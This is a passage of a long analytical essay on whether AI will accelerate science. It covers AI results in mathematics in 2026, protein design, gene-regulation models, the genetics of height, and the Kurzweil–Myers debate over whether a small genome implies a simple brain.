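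Naam had earlier made a similar argument with numbers. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure does not fit his premise, because the team has already designed something twice as intelligent as itself. By the same rule, that AI could design a successor about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team, and the next would be about 3.4 times as intelligent. The sequence levels off at 4 times the team's intelligence. If each AI could add to its predecessor's design without starting afresh, intelligence would keep rising at a steady rate. In both cases progress continues beyond the first step, but there is no explosion.

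The usual reply to Thorstad is that research effort may grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. In the chip figures, effort rose 18-fold over the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. At that rate, growth speeds up if each doubling also adds more than 14 per cent to research effort, and slows down if it adds less.

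A faster chip helps a human engineer only a little. But if AI programs did all the research, doubling the available computing power would let a company run twice as many of them, increasing research effort by 100 per cent. On these numbers, chip progress could accelerate even if the study that Thorstad relies on is correct. Doubling the number of researchers seldom doubles the number of discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments and factories, but the gap between 14 and 100 per cent is large.

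Bloom and colleagues estimate that, across the whole American economy, each doubling of productivity takes between eight and nine times as much research effort as the one before. At that rate, doubling the number of researchers each time would be far from enough. Thorstad's argument is therefore weakest for computing and much stronger for an economy that includes farms, hospitals and building sites.

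### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics sped up more than any other field in 2026. If discovery gets harder as knowledge grows, it should have been one of the hardest fields to speed up, because people have been working on it for thousands of years. The LessWrong author djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

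The results do not appear to be mostly easy cases. Critics had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can disprove a general statement with a single case. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones among the top 300 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 21 per cent, for the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released on 6 October.

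The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao had thought in October that a proof was unlikely before 2050.

These discoveries were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's release cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. That excludes the cost of training the model and of the failures, of which there were many. OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems to its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and has not said which ones they failed to solve. The remaining problems may prove much harder, and six months is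 too short to tell.

AI probably made the most difference by reducing the burden of learning. A mathematician needs years to master one or two specialities, whereas a language model starts with some knowledge of them all. Alpöge wrote that the Riemann proof drew on far more mathematics than he had imagined necessary. The need to learn so much may therefore have slowed human researchers much more than it slows AI.

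But Allen and Greaves defined the brake in terms of understanding, and mathematicians do not yet understand much of what AI has proved. Alpöge's proof first appeared as 17 million lines of computer code. Others soon shortened it to as few as 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it and compared the method to strip-mining. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, though he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some.

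Results without understanding might be enough for medicine, since doctors have often used drugs before anyone knew how they worked. But results are harder to get in biology than in mathematics. A proof checker identifies the line where an argument fails, so a model can correct itself thousands of times without running an experiment. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and a failed trial may not reveal which of many assumptions was wrong. Mathematicians also start with all their axioms, while biologists still have to measure many of the facts they would need to reason from, such as which of a synapse's proteins interact.

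People disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Defector's essay places the sciences on a scale from deduction to experiment and predicts that AI will have more trouble towards the experimental end. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

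Even on Yudkowsky's view, a test's speed matters as well as its clarity. A clinical trial can show definitively whether a drug works, but it may take years. Suppose a new treatment needs three years of design and seven years of trials. An AI that completed the design in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to seven.

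## From the genetic code to a body

Clinical trials take years partly because nobody can calculate what a change to a gene or a protein will do to a whole person. Biologists mastered the genetic code, in the strict sense of the term, in the 1960s, although some critics of Kurzweil's medical forecasts conclude that it is too complex to master. Biologists still cannot predict a whole body from its genome, though they have come much closer at some stages of the process than at others.

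### The genetic code in the strict sense

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. To make a protein, a cell reads the letters of a gene three at a time. Four letters can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets. Of these, 61 each specify one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins, and the other three mark the end of the protein. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei worked out the meaning of the first triplet in 1961. They added RNA made of one repeated letter to an extract of bacteria, and the extract produced a chain of one repeated amino acid. By 1966 biologists had worked out the meaning of all 64 triplets.

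Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, a table for converting a gene into the chain of amino acids it encodes. In an afternoon, a student can write a program that does the conversion. But nobody can predict from the table alone when a cell will make the chain, how much it will make, or what the chain will do.

### One gene from sequence to skeleton

Cells use the gene ACAN to make aggrecan, a protein that helps cartilage resist pressure. A cell first copies the gene into RNA, then cuts out the stretches that do not code for protein and joins the rest. Other proteins influence where it cuts, so one gene can produce different versions of a protein in different tissues. The cell then uses the genetic code to translate this RNA into a chain of about 2,500 amino acids.

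Parts of the chain fold up as the amino acids attract and repel one another and the water around them. These physical forces determine the shape, which is not in the table of triplets. Enzymes made from other genes then attach about a hundred sugar chains to the amino acid chain, and the sugars' negative charges draw water into the cartilage.

Almost every cell in the body carries the ACAN gene, but few outside cartilage make much aggrecan. Cartilage cells make a lot of it because they contain SOX9, a protein that attaches to DNA near the gene and helps switch it on. Whether a cell contains SOX9 depends on its position in the embryo and the signals it received from its neighbours, so the cell's history matters as well as its DNA.

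In a child, cartilage cells near the ends of the long bones form growth plates. The cells divide, line up in columns and swell, and bone then replaces them, which lengthens the limb. Cells near the end of the bone release a signal that keeps others dividing. Cells beyond its reach begin to swell and release a second signal, which makes the cells at the end release more of the first. The thickness of the growth plate therefore depends partly on how far molecules travel through the tissue, a distance that no single gene specifies.

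The final length of the bone also depends on the rest of the body. Growth hormone speeds growth up, poor nutrition slows it down, and oestrogen closes the growth plates around the end of puberty in both boys and girls. People with one broken copy of ACAN often stop growing early. ScienceAlert's *Rare Genetic Variants Linked to Human Height Differences of Almost 7 Inches* reports that a study of 1.45 million people, published in *Nature* in November 2026, linked such variants to an average height loss of about 17 centimetres. The researchers found that figure by comparing people, and nobody could have calculated it from the sequence of ACAN.

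### Myers's argument

In August 2010, the press reported that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade and thought the genome contained the brain's design. Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* with the following argument.

1. A genome contains instructions for making molecules and for responding to signals, but no plan of the finished brain.
2. The brain takes shape during development, as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.
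3. To derive a brain from a genome, one would therefore have to simulate its development.
4. That would require knowing how every protein involved folds, how it interacts with the others, and what state each cell and its neighbours are in.
5. Biologists cannot calculate these things from DNA and have to discover them by experiment.
6. Therefore nobody will soon derive a brain from a genome.

"The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote. He considered development itself the program. His examples included RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that activates one group of proteins involved in cell growth and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) added that development also needs input from outside the body. For example, the visual cortex organises itself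 properly only if it receives input from the eyes.

Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said he had mentioned the genome only to argue that the brain is simpler than some people suppose. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers replied that Kurzweil had still not measured how much biologists knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning.

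ACAN supports the first two steps of Myers's argument. The third is true for anyone who tries to derive a brain from its genome alone, but people can predict, edit or design parts of living things without doing that. In the fourth, he wrote that nobody could simulate a brain without knowing in complete detail how RHEB works. That is a very high standard, since a simulation with only a rough account of RHEB might be good enough for many purposes.

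Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unfamiliar protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He also predicted that nobody would have measured every interaction of every protein in the developing brain. He was right on both counts, and would have been right about 2026 as well. But the word "complete" made these safe predictions, and biologists have since done part of what he considered impossible.

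### The shapes of proteins

Myers called protein folding an unsolved problem and an essential first step. Ten years later, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. By 2022 the company had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists had catalogued.

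AlphaFold did this without simulating how a protein folds. It learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. It is therefore possible to predict the result of a complicated process without following its steps, which Myers overlooks in his third step.

A protein's shape, however, falls far short of describing what the protein does. Many proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape, including the part of aggrecan that carries most of its sugar chains. Newer programs can often predict how two proteins fit together, but not how much of each a particular cell contains or whether the two ever come into contact. The obstacle Myers described, calculating a protein's interactions with tens of thousands of others, therefore remains.

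### Designing new proteins

Protein designers look for an amino-acid sequence that will do a chosen job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.2, did part of this work. Researchers gave the model the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code to generate suitable shapes, and a specialised program proposed the amino acids.

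The laboratory tested 322 candidate proteins and found that 35, or 10.9 per cent, bound their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eighteen of the 35 bound the immune protein IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them.

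A designer can succeed with this low rate because one good protein is enough. If each candidate has an 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests twenty has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. But a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, as Kasanmascheff points out in *OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models of reproducing proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that its model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions for one new shape, and both showed signs of binding.

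OpenAI's models are much worse at predicting the shape of a whole protein from its sequence. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* gives an average score of 0.38 for the company's internal model and 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and scores below 0.5 usually mean the overall shape is wrong. A designer can choose a shape that is easy to build and discard the failures, but someone predicting the shape of a natural protein has to work with the sequence it has. Even so, the designers used specialised prediction programs to help choose which candidates to make.

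### Switching genes on and off

More than 98 per cent of the variation in human DNA lies outside the stretches that encode proteins, where the table of triplets does not apply. Much of it has no known effect, but some of it changes when and where cells use their genes. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts such changes. AlphaGenome takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given cell type. Researchers compare its predictions for the same stretch with and without a mutation. AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best earlier models in 25 of 26 tests on the effects of mutations.

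In some leukaemias, a tiny insertion 7,500 DNA letters from the gene TAL1 increases the gene's activity. AlphaGenome predicted that the insertion creates a binding site for the protein MYB, that chemical marks typical of active DNA appear there, and that TAL1 becomes more active. Researchers had already found the same chain of events in laboratory experiments.

AlphaGenome is better at predicting the direction of a change in gene activity than its size. Avsec and colleagues compared its predictions with 17,675 measured effects. The correlation was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it fell to 0.10 when they compared only the sizes of the effects, ignoring direction. The model also has trouble with switches more than 100,000 letters from their gene and with differences between cell types. Avsec and colleagues add that it is of limited use for complex traits because these also depend on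 development and the environment, which is close to what Myers argued.

Other models generate DNA sequences as well as interpret them. The Arc Institute in California trained one, Evo 2, on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and released it in 2025. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to design complete new genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses. The researchers did this without a full account of how the virus's genes interact. But the natural virus's genome has only about 5,400 letters, less than 1/500,000 of the human genome's length, and the virus does not grow from an embryo.

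### How cells respond

Biologists can now switch a chosen gene on or off with CRISPR and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several teams have trained deep-learning models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with some very simple rules. They used experiments in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. For each pair, the simplest useful rule adds up the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

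effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

For example, if A doubles the activity of another gene and B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule. In tests on single genes the models had not encountered, none consistently beat a rule that always predicted the average result of earlier experiments. *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, also found that simple averages did about as well as three leading methods.

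Adding worked well because genes seldom interacted strongly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a third gene that might respond to it, and found an interaction in 5,035, or 4 per cent. Interactions were about as rare as in the yeast experiments. But they matter most for understanding what is special about a pair of genes, and no model was better at predicting them than a rule that always predicted no change. The experimenters could switch on each of these genes at will, but they had to run the experiment to learn what would happen.

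The evidence became more favourable to the models in 2026. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on more than 564 million cell states. The model was the only one in the company's comparison to beat the population average in all 32 tests. Researchers also used it to search for drugs that make tumour cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. Several of the drugs it identified worked on thyroid cancer cells in the laboratory, and the immune cells then destroyed tumour cells they had previously failed to kill.

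Illumina, a sequencing company, won a 2026 contest with about 1,500 competitors to predict how unfamiliar cell lines would respond to reduced gene activity. The contest ranked the predictions against each other, so the win doesn't show how accurate Illumina's were. In July, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method still did as well as or better than several deep-learning models on four datasets. According to the 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, it remains an open question whether deep-learning models or simpler methods predict better, because the ranking depends on how researchers measure success.

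CellGemma has passed a test that earlier models failed. A harder test would be to beat the most accurate method in the 2025 benchmark, a simple linear model trained on CRISPR experiments in another type of cell. That method's success suggests that the models lack experimental data more than computing power. Myllia Biotechnology says the same, although it sells such data. If so, progress will depend on how fast laboratories can run experiments. Laboratories are getting faster, and Illumina's collection of results already covers more than 200 cell lines.

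### The genetics of height

To predict a trait of the whole body, geneticists skip the earlier stages and compare the DNA of many people. For height, they look for variants that are more common among tall people than short ones. Height suits this method because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited.

*Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* gives the results of the first large studies, and *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* gives those of the 2010 study. The largest study is *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022).

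| Year | People studied | Variants or regions found | Height variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | More than 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | More than 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| 2018 | Up to 700,000 | 3,290 | About 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

When Myers wrote, geneticists could explain about a tenth of the variation in height. Twelve years later, they could explain four times as much by studying about thirty times as many people, without simulating growth plates.

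Explaining 40 per cent of the variation still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person's height. Adult heights within one sex typically have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so about 95 per cent of men are within 14 centimetres of the male average. A prediction from DNA narrows that range to about 11 centimetres on either side of the predicted height. Predictions from DNA reached this level in 2022, but researchers had already found in 2009 that the average height of a person's parents, which Francis Galton used as a predictor in the 1880s, also explained about 40 per cent of the variation.

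Studying more people of European ancestry will reveal little more about how common variants affect height, because the 12,111 variants already account for nearly all of that effect. Technology Networks' *Largest DNA Study Finds Genes Explain 74% of Height Differences* reports that genetic factors of every kind explain about 74 per cent of height differences, so much of the genetic effect that common variants do not explain must come from rarer ones. The 2026 study that measured the effect of ACAN looked for rare variants that alter proteins. ERR Novaator's *Haruldane geenivariant võib vähendada inimese pikkust kuni 17 sentimeetrit* reports that a single such variant can have a large effect, but so few people carry them that together they explain only 3.97 per cent of the variation.

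The 40 per cent also applies only to people of European ancestry. In other populations, the same variants explain 10 to 20 per cent. Yengo and colleagues found that the effects themselves are similar across populations. But many of the 12,111 variants probably do not affect height and merely tend to occur near others that do, and this pattern differs between populations. Knowing which variants actually affect height would make the results easier to apply to other populations.

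The formula would work much worse for designing a person. Suppose all 12,111 variants have equal effects and half of all copies in the population are the taller version. To explain 40 per cent of the variation, each taller copy must add about 0.6 millimetres. The average person has 12,111 taller copies out of a possible 24,222, so someone with all of them would be almost seven metres taller than average. Real variants differ in effect and frequency, but the body would fail long before it reached that height. The formula describes the combinations that existing people have, and extending it this far is as unreliable as extending von Foerster's population curve to 2026.

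Animal breeders have pushed traits far beyond their original range without understanding development. Between 1957 and 2005, they more than quadrupled the weight of an eight-week-old meat chicken. They measured each generation and bred from the best birds, so they could notice problems as they arose. Chickens were bred at roughly one generation a year, and the same number of human generations would take more than a thousand years.

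### Changing a body that has finished growing

Gene editing has worked best in tissues that the body keeps renewing. Casgevy helps patients because bone marrow makes new blood cells throughout life, so cells from the edited marrow gradually replace the old ones. An adult's growth plates have closed, so repairing the ACAN gene in every cell would not make them taller. Gene editing can now correct many genes, but it cannot make the body repeat the stage of development when those genes had their effect.

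Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are therefore much easier to fulfil than others. Medicines that lengthen healthy life can act on one protein or one renewable tissue at a time, and better protein models help with that directly. Thoroughly redesigning the body would require reliable predictions about gene combinations that no person has had, and nobody has shown that any current model can make such predictions.

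But people can sometimes change what development has built without understanding how it was built. Surgeons don't need to know anything about ACAN to add several centimetres to an adult's legs by cutting the bones and slowly pulling the ends apart while new bone fills the gap.

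## Whether a small genome means a simple brain

Kurzweil argues that because the genome is small, the brain's design must be simple enough for engineers to work out within decades. He uses the genome to judge how hard the brain will be to understand, and does not propose to grow a brain from it.

### Kurzweil's argument

1. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, or roughly 50 million after compression.
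2. The brain's innate design comes from the genome.
3. That design therefore contains no more information than the genome.
4. Engineers already handle programs of that size, so the brain's design is manageable.

DNA has four letters, so two bits can record each one. The genome's three billion letters therefore take six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up. His estimate of its size after compression has varied. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he put it at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes and called the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. According to a press report of his 2010 talk, which Myers quotes, he assigned half of 50 million bytes to the brain and converted that half into a million lines of code.

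Kurzweil reaches these figures by removing repetition, such as the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He calls the compression lossless, meaning that one could recover the original exactly. But the copies of Alu differ slightly, and a lossless method has to record those differences. Programs designed for DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. His range is more plausible as an estimate of the functional part of the genome. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 75 million bytes.

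Either figure is tiny compared with a list of the brain's connections. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 100 trillion synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 trillion bytes. That is about 600,000 times the size of the whole genome and 9 million times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes.

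A genome can be large enough to list the connections of a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect needs 302 × 302 bits, or about 91,000. Its genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is too small to contain such a table for the human brain, and Kurzweil has never said that it does. He thinks the genome specifies processes that wire the brain partly at random and then let it organise itself.

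### What description length measures

Kolmogorov complexity is a precise mathematical version of the idea behind step 3. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program of a few lines can print the first million digits of pi, so their description length is small even though they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

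For a newborn's brain, the corresponding limit is roughly

description of the brain ≤ genome + cell and its chemistry + environment and chance

Kurzweil keeps only the first term on the right. Leaving out chance is reasonable if "design" means what brains grown from the same genome have in common. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, and both their brains work even though their exact wiring differs. A full list of one twin's connections would be enormously long, but much of it would describe wiring that arose by chance.

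Kurzweil argues that the brain's outer layers contain a billion repeated modules. The neurologist Steven Novella replied in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that the modules are not simply repeated, because each has its own meaningful connections to other regions and to the body. But giving each module just one bit of separate instructions would take 125 million bytes, more than Kurzweil allows for the entire compressed genome. The differences between modules must therefore come mostly from general rules, chance or experience.

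However, a genome's size sets only an upper limit on how much information it can hold about the brain. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but no one thinks its brain is 40 times as complex.

### Myers, Kurzweil and the cell around the genome

Kurzweil complained in 2010 that Myers had mistaken this argument for a plan to derive the brain from its genome, and his earlier writing supports him. In a 2006 essay, he had already said that researchers would discover the brain's principles by looking inside it and modelling its regions. But he also wrote in that essay that "the design is contained in the genome", which is the premise Myers objected to.

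Novella pointed out that Kurzweil and Myers agreed that researchers must examine the brain itself, but he rejected Kurzweil's inference that a small genome means a simple brain. He agreed more with Myers, though he thought Myers was too harsh and credited Kurzweil with seeing that some technologies improve exponentially.

Myers's strongest argument is that a genome depends on the chemistry of the cell. Myers calculated that Kurzweil's method would reduce the protein RHEB to about 12 bytes of code. The gene can be short because chemistry folds the protein and brings it into contact with others. Programmers of a computer simulation would have to supply that chemistry as well, so a million lines of code for the genome's share would not be the whole program.

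Nobody has measured how many bytes the cell would add. The egg contains proteins, RNA and structures that the genome needs before it can do anything. But much of this machinery is common to many animals, and the mother's cells built most of it from her own genes. It is unlikely to contain a separate wiring plan for a human brain. The objection therefore raises Kurzweil's limit by an unknown amount but does not remove it.

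In his second reply, Myers argued that a small amount of starting information does not limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding more. He wrote that counting the transistors in a processor does not show how much information is in the games that run on it. This is true, because programmers write the games separately. The closest equivalent in the brain is learning. Interactions that follow fixed rules from a fixed start add nothing to the description length, however intricate the result.

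### A short program with results that are hard to predict

A cellular automaton shows that a short description may reveal little. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time according to a fixed rule. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes one such rule, in which a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same.

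| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000001 |
| 1 | 000011 |
| 2 | 000111 |
| 3 | 001101 |
| 4 | 011111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

The cellular automaton Rule 110 can be stated in eight bits, one for each combination of values that a cell and its two neighbours can have. Yet with a suitable starting pattern, it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that eight simple rules can be enough to make shortcuts impossible, which is slightly stronger than what mathematicians have proved. Woods and Neary explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) that even a machine with a huge number of processors could not predict Rule 110 very quickly unless P = NC. Most computer scientists think P = NC is false, because it would mean that every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps could be solved dramatically faster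 by sharing the work among many processors.

For a related automaton, Rule 30, even that is uncertain. Its central column looks random, and when the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram ran the rule, the column did not settle into a repeating pattern within the first billion steps. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he offered money for proofs about the column. One of the prize problems is to determine whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n computational steps. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) still treated the problem as open in September 2026.

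The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger thinks brains develop in a similar way. In a passage in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he describes a feedback loop in which active genes make products that change which genes become active next. He concludes that the only way to know the finished wiring is to go through the steps, and that anyone who wants a humanlike mind must do the same.

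If he is right, a small genome does not make the brain predictable. But the brain's design could still be short, and Kurzweil intends to study finished brains, so he does not need to predict them. Development is also probably easier to predict than the hardest cases of Rule 110. Changing one cell in the automaton's starting row can change the outcome of a computation, whereas embryos reach much the same form despite constant small disturbances.

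### Finding the short description

Seeing a result does not necessarily reveal the rule that produced it. A programmer could find the rule behind the rows in the table by trying all 256 possible eight-bit rules, but every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits. Researchers would not search blindly, but an answer's length is a poor guide to how long it will take to find. Mathematicians have also proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every object.

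Biologists already have a short description of the brain's innate design in the genome, but it works only inside a living cell. Kurzweil needs a version that people can understand and that a computer can run in a reasonable time. That version may be much longer than the genome, because a short program can take far too long to run.

Even when the rule is known, working backwards can be hard. In his *Book Review* of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, Aaronson considered the problem of finding a starting row that satisfies some extra condition and leads to a given final row under Rule 110. He noted that to prove this problem NP-complete (as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check), someone would have to show that Rule 110 can imitate computers efficiently. Cook reports that Neary and Woods later did so. But Aaronson also proved that a fast method solves nearly all cases.

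Nobody knows whether the brain is one of the hard cases, and expert opinion about how hard it is to search can change suddenly. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Many computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis, which holds that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer.

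### What learning adds

Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answered that there is no such brain, because the brain's systems organise themselves in response to use. For example, the language areas need exposure to language, and the motor system needs to work against gravity. He acknowledged that Kurzweil might have been trying to distinguish the brain's design from the memories and knowledge it contains.

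The argument from the genome's small size applies to a generic human brain but not to a particular person's. Myers made this point about Kurzweil himself, who could not be copied with a billion identical modules. Uploading has to preserve the connections that hold someone's memories, so the relevant quantity of data is much closer to 460 trillion bytes than to 50 million.

The same division exists in AI. The code that defines and trains a basic language model can be under a thousand lines long, while the numbers a large model learns may fill hundreds of billions of bytes. This supports Kurzweil's view that a machine can become intelligent without trillions of lines of code, but it doesn't help anyone recover what a particular brain has learned.

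### The genomic bottleneck

Some AI researchers infer from the genome's small size that nearly everything in the brain must be learned. Hiesinger told TechTalks that this is a bad argument, because growth can produce far more than a gigabyte of structure from a gigabyte of genome. Zador also rejects the argument, citing animal behaviour. Colts walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

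Zador concludes that much of the wiring behind such behaviour is innate and that the genome stores it as compressed rules. He calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects the bottleneck helps animals, because a small genome has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

Kurzweil thinks the brain's design is easy to copy because the genome is small. Zador's account suggests that the design may still be hard to find, because evolution reached it by testing quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador recommended that AI researchers borrow from that design, since he thought only a machine built like a brain could match human abilities.

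That conclusion has held up poorly for language and reasoning. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in either. Seven years later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports. Claude's wiring did not come from rules in a genome. The proof has no bearing on Zador's physical examples, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher.

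His idea of compressed wiring has held up better. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) started with a network of 636,010 adjustable numbers that recognises handwritten digits. They gave each artificial neuron a ten-bit label. Small generator networks, with 1,973 adjustable numbers in total, then computed the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joined. The large network wired this way recognised 94 per cent of unfamiliar digits before any further training, compared with 10 per cent by chance and 98 per cent for a fully trained network.

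The experiment shows that a short description can produce a working network, but it compressed the network 322-fold, while the human brain would need about 600,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues found the small generators by repeatedly training the large network and fitting the generators to it, over 500 rounds, so they had to solve the problem at full size to discover the short solution. The generators they trained on digits also gave no advantage when the task changed to recognising clothes.

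Repeated modules make compression easier. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small generator to connect copies of one module in a network that performs memory tasks. Adding copies hardly increased the number of values they had to train, whereas training the network directly required a new set for each copy. When the modules were small, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better.

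Chemical signals that spread through tissue cannot easily mark positions across a whole brain, because the distances are too great. Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues (2026), in *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development*, propose that cells also inherit information about their position from their ancestor cells. In mice and zebrafish, they found patterns of gene activity that cover both large and small distances and can be read from small sets of genes. If cells do use these patterns, a few inherited labels could help organise a very large brain.

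### What the genome's size implies about dates

Part of Kurzweil's argument holds despite these objections. The innate features that human brains share must come from rules far shorter than a list of the brain's connections, so engineers do not need trillions of lines of code to describe those features. The exact limit on the length of the rules is uncertain because nobody knows how much information the cell contributes. The argument does not extend to what a person has learned, so it does not support Kurzweil's forecast of uploading by about 2040.

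The genome's small size also doesn't indicate when researchers will understand the generic brain. The genome was just as small in 1900, when biologists did not yet know what genes were made of. In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, but that period has ended and they have not done so.

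## The neural code and the mind

John Horgan thinks nobody will copy or redesign minds without first working out the neural code, the rules that relate the activity of neurons to thoughts and memories. He made the case in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 and updated it in 2016 in "The Singularity and the Neural Code" for *Scientific American*.

1. To upload a mind, or to add memories and abilities to a brain, engineers must translate between neural activity and mental content.
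2. They can do that only if they know the neural code.
3. Neuroscientists have several candidates for the code, all with serious flaws.
4. There may be no general code to find, because brains seem to use different codes for different jobs, and each person's brain is unique.
5. Therefore the speed of computers is a poor guide to when people will be able to upload their minds.

Singularitarians often compare computers with brains by counting operations. Suppose a brain has a quadrillion synapses, each synapse handles ten action potentials (or "spikes") a second, and each spike counts as one operation:

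10¹⁵ synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is ten quadrillion operations a second, or 10 petaflops. Horgan noted in 2016 that some supercomputers were already faster.

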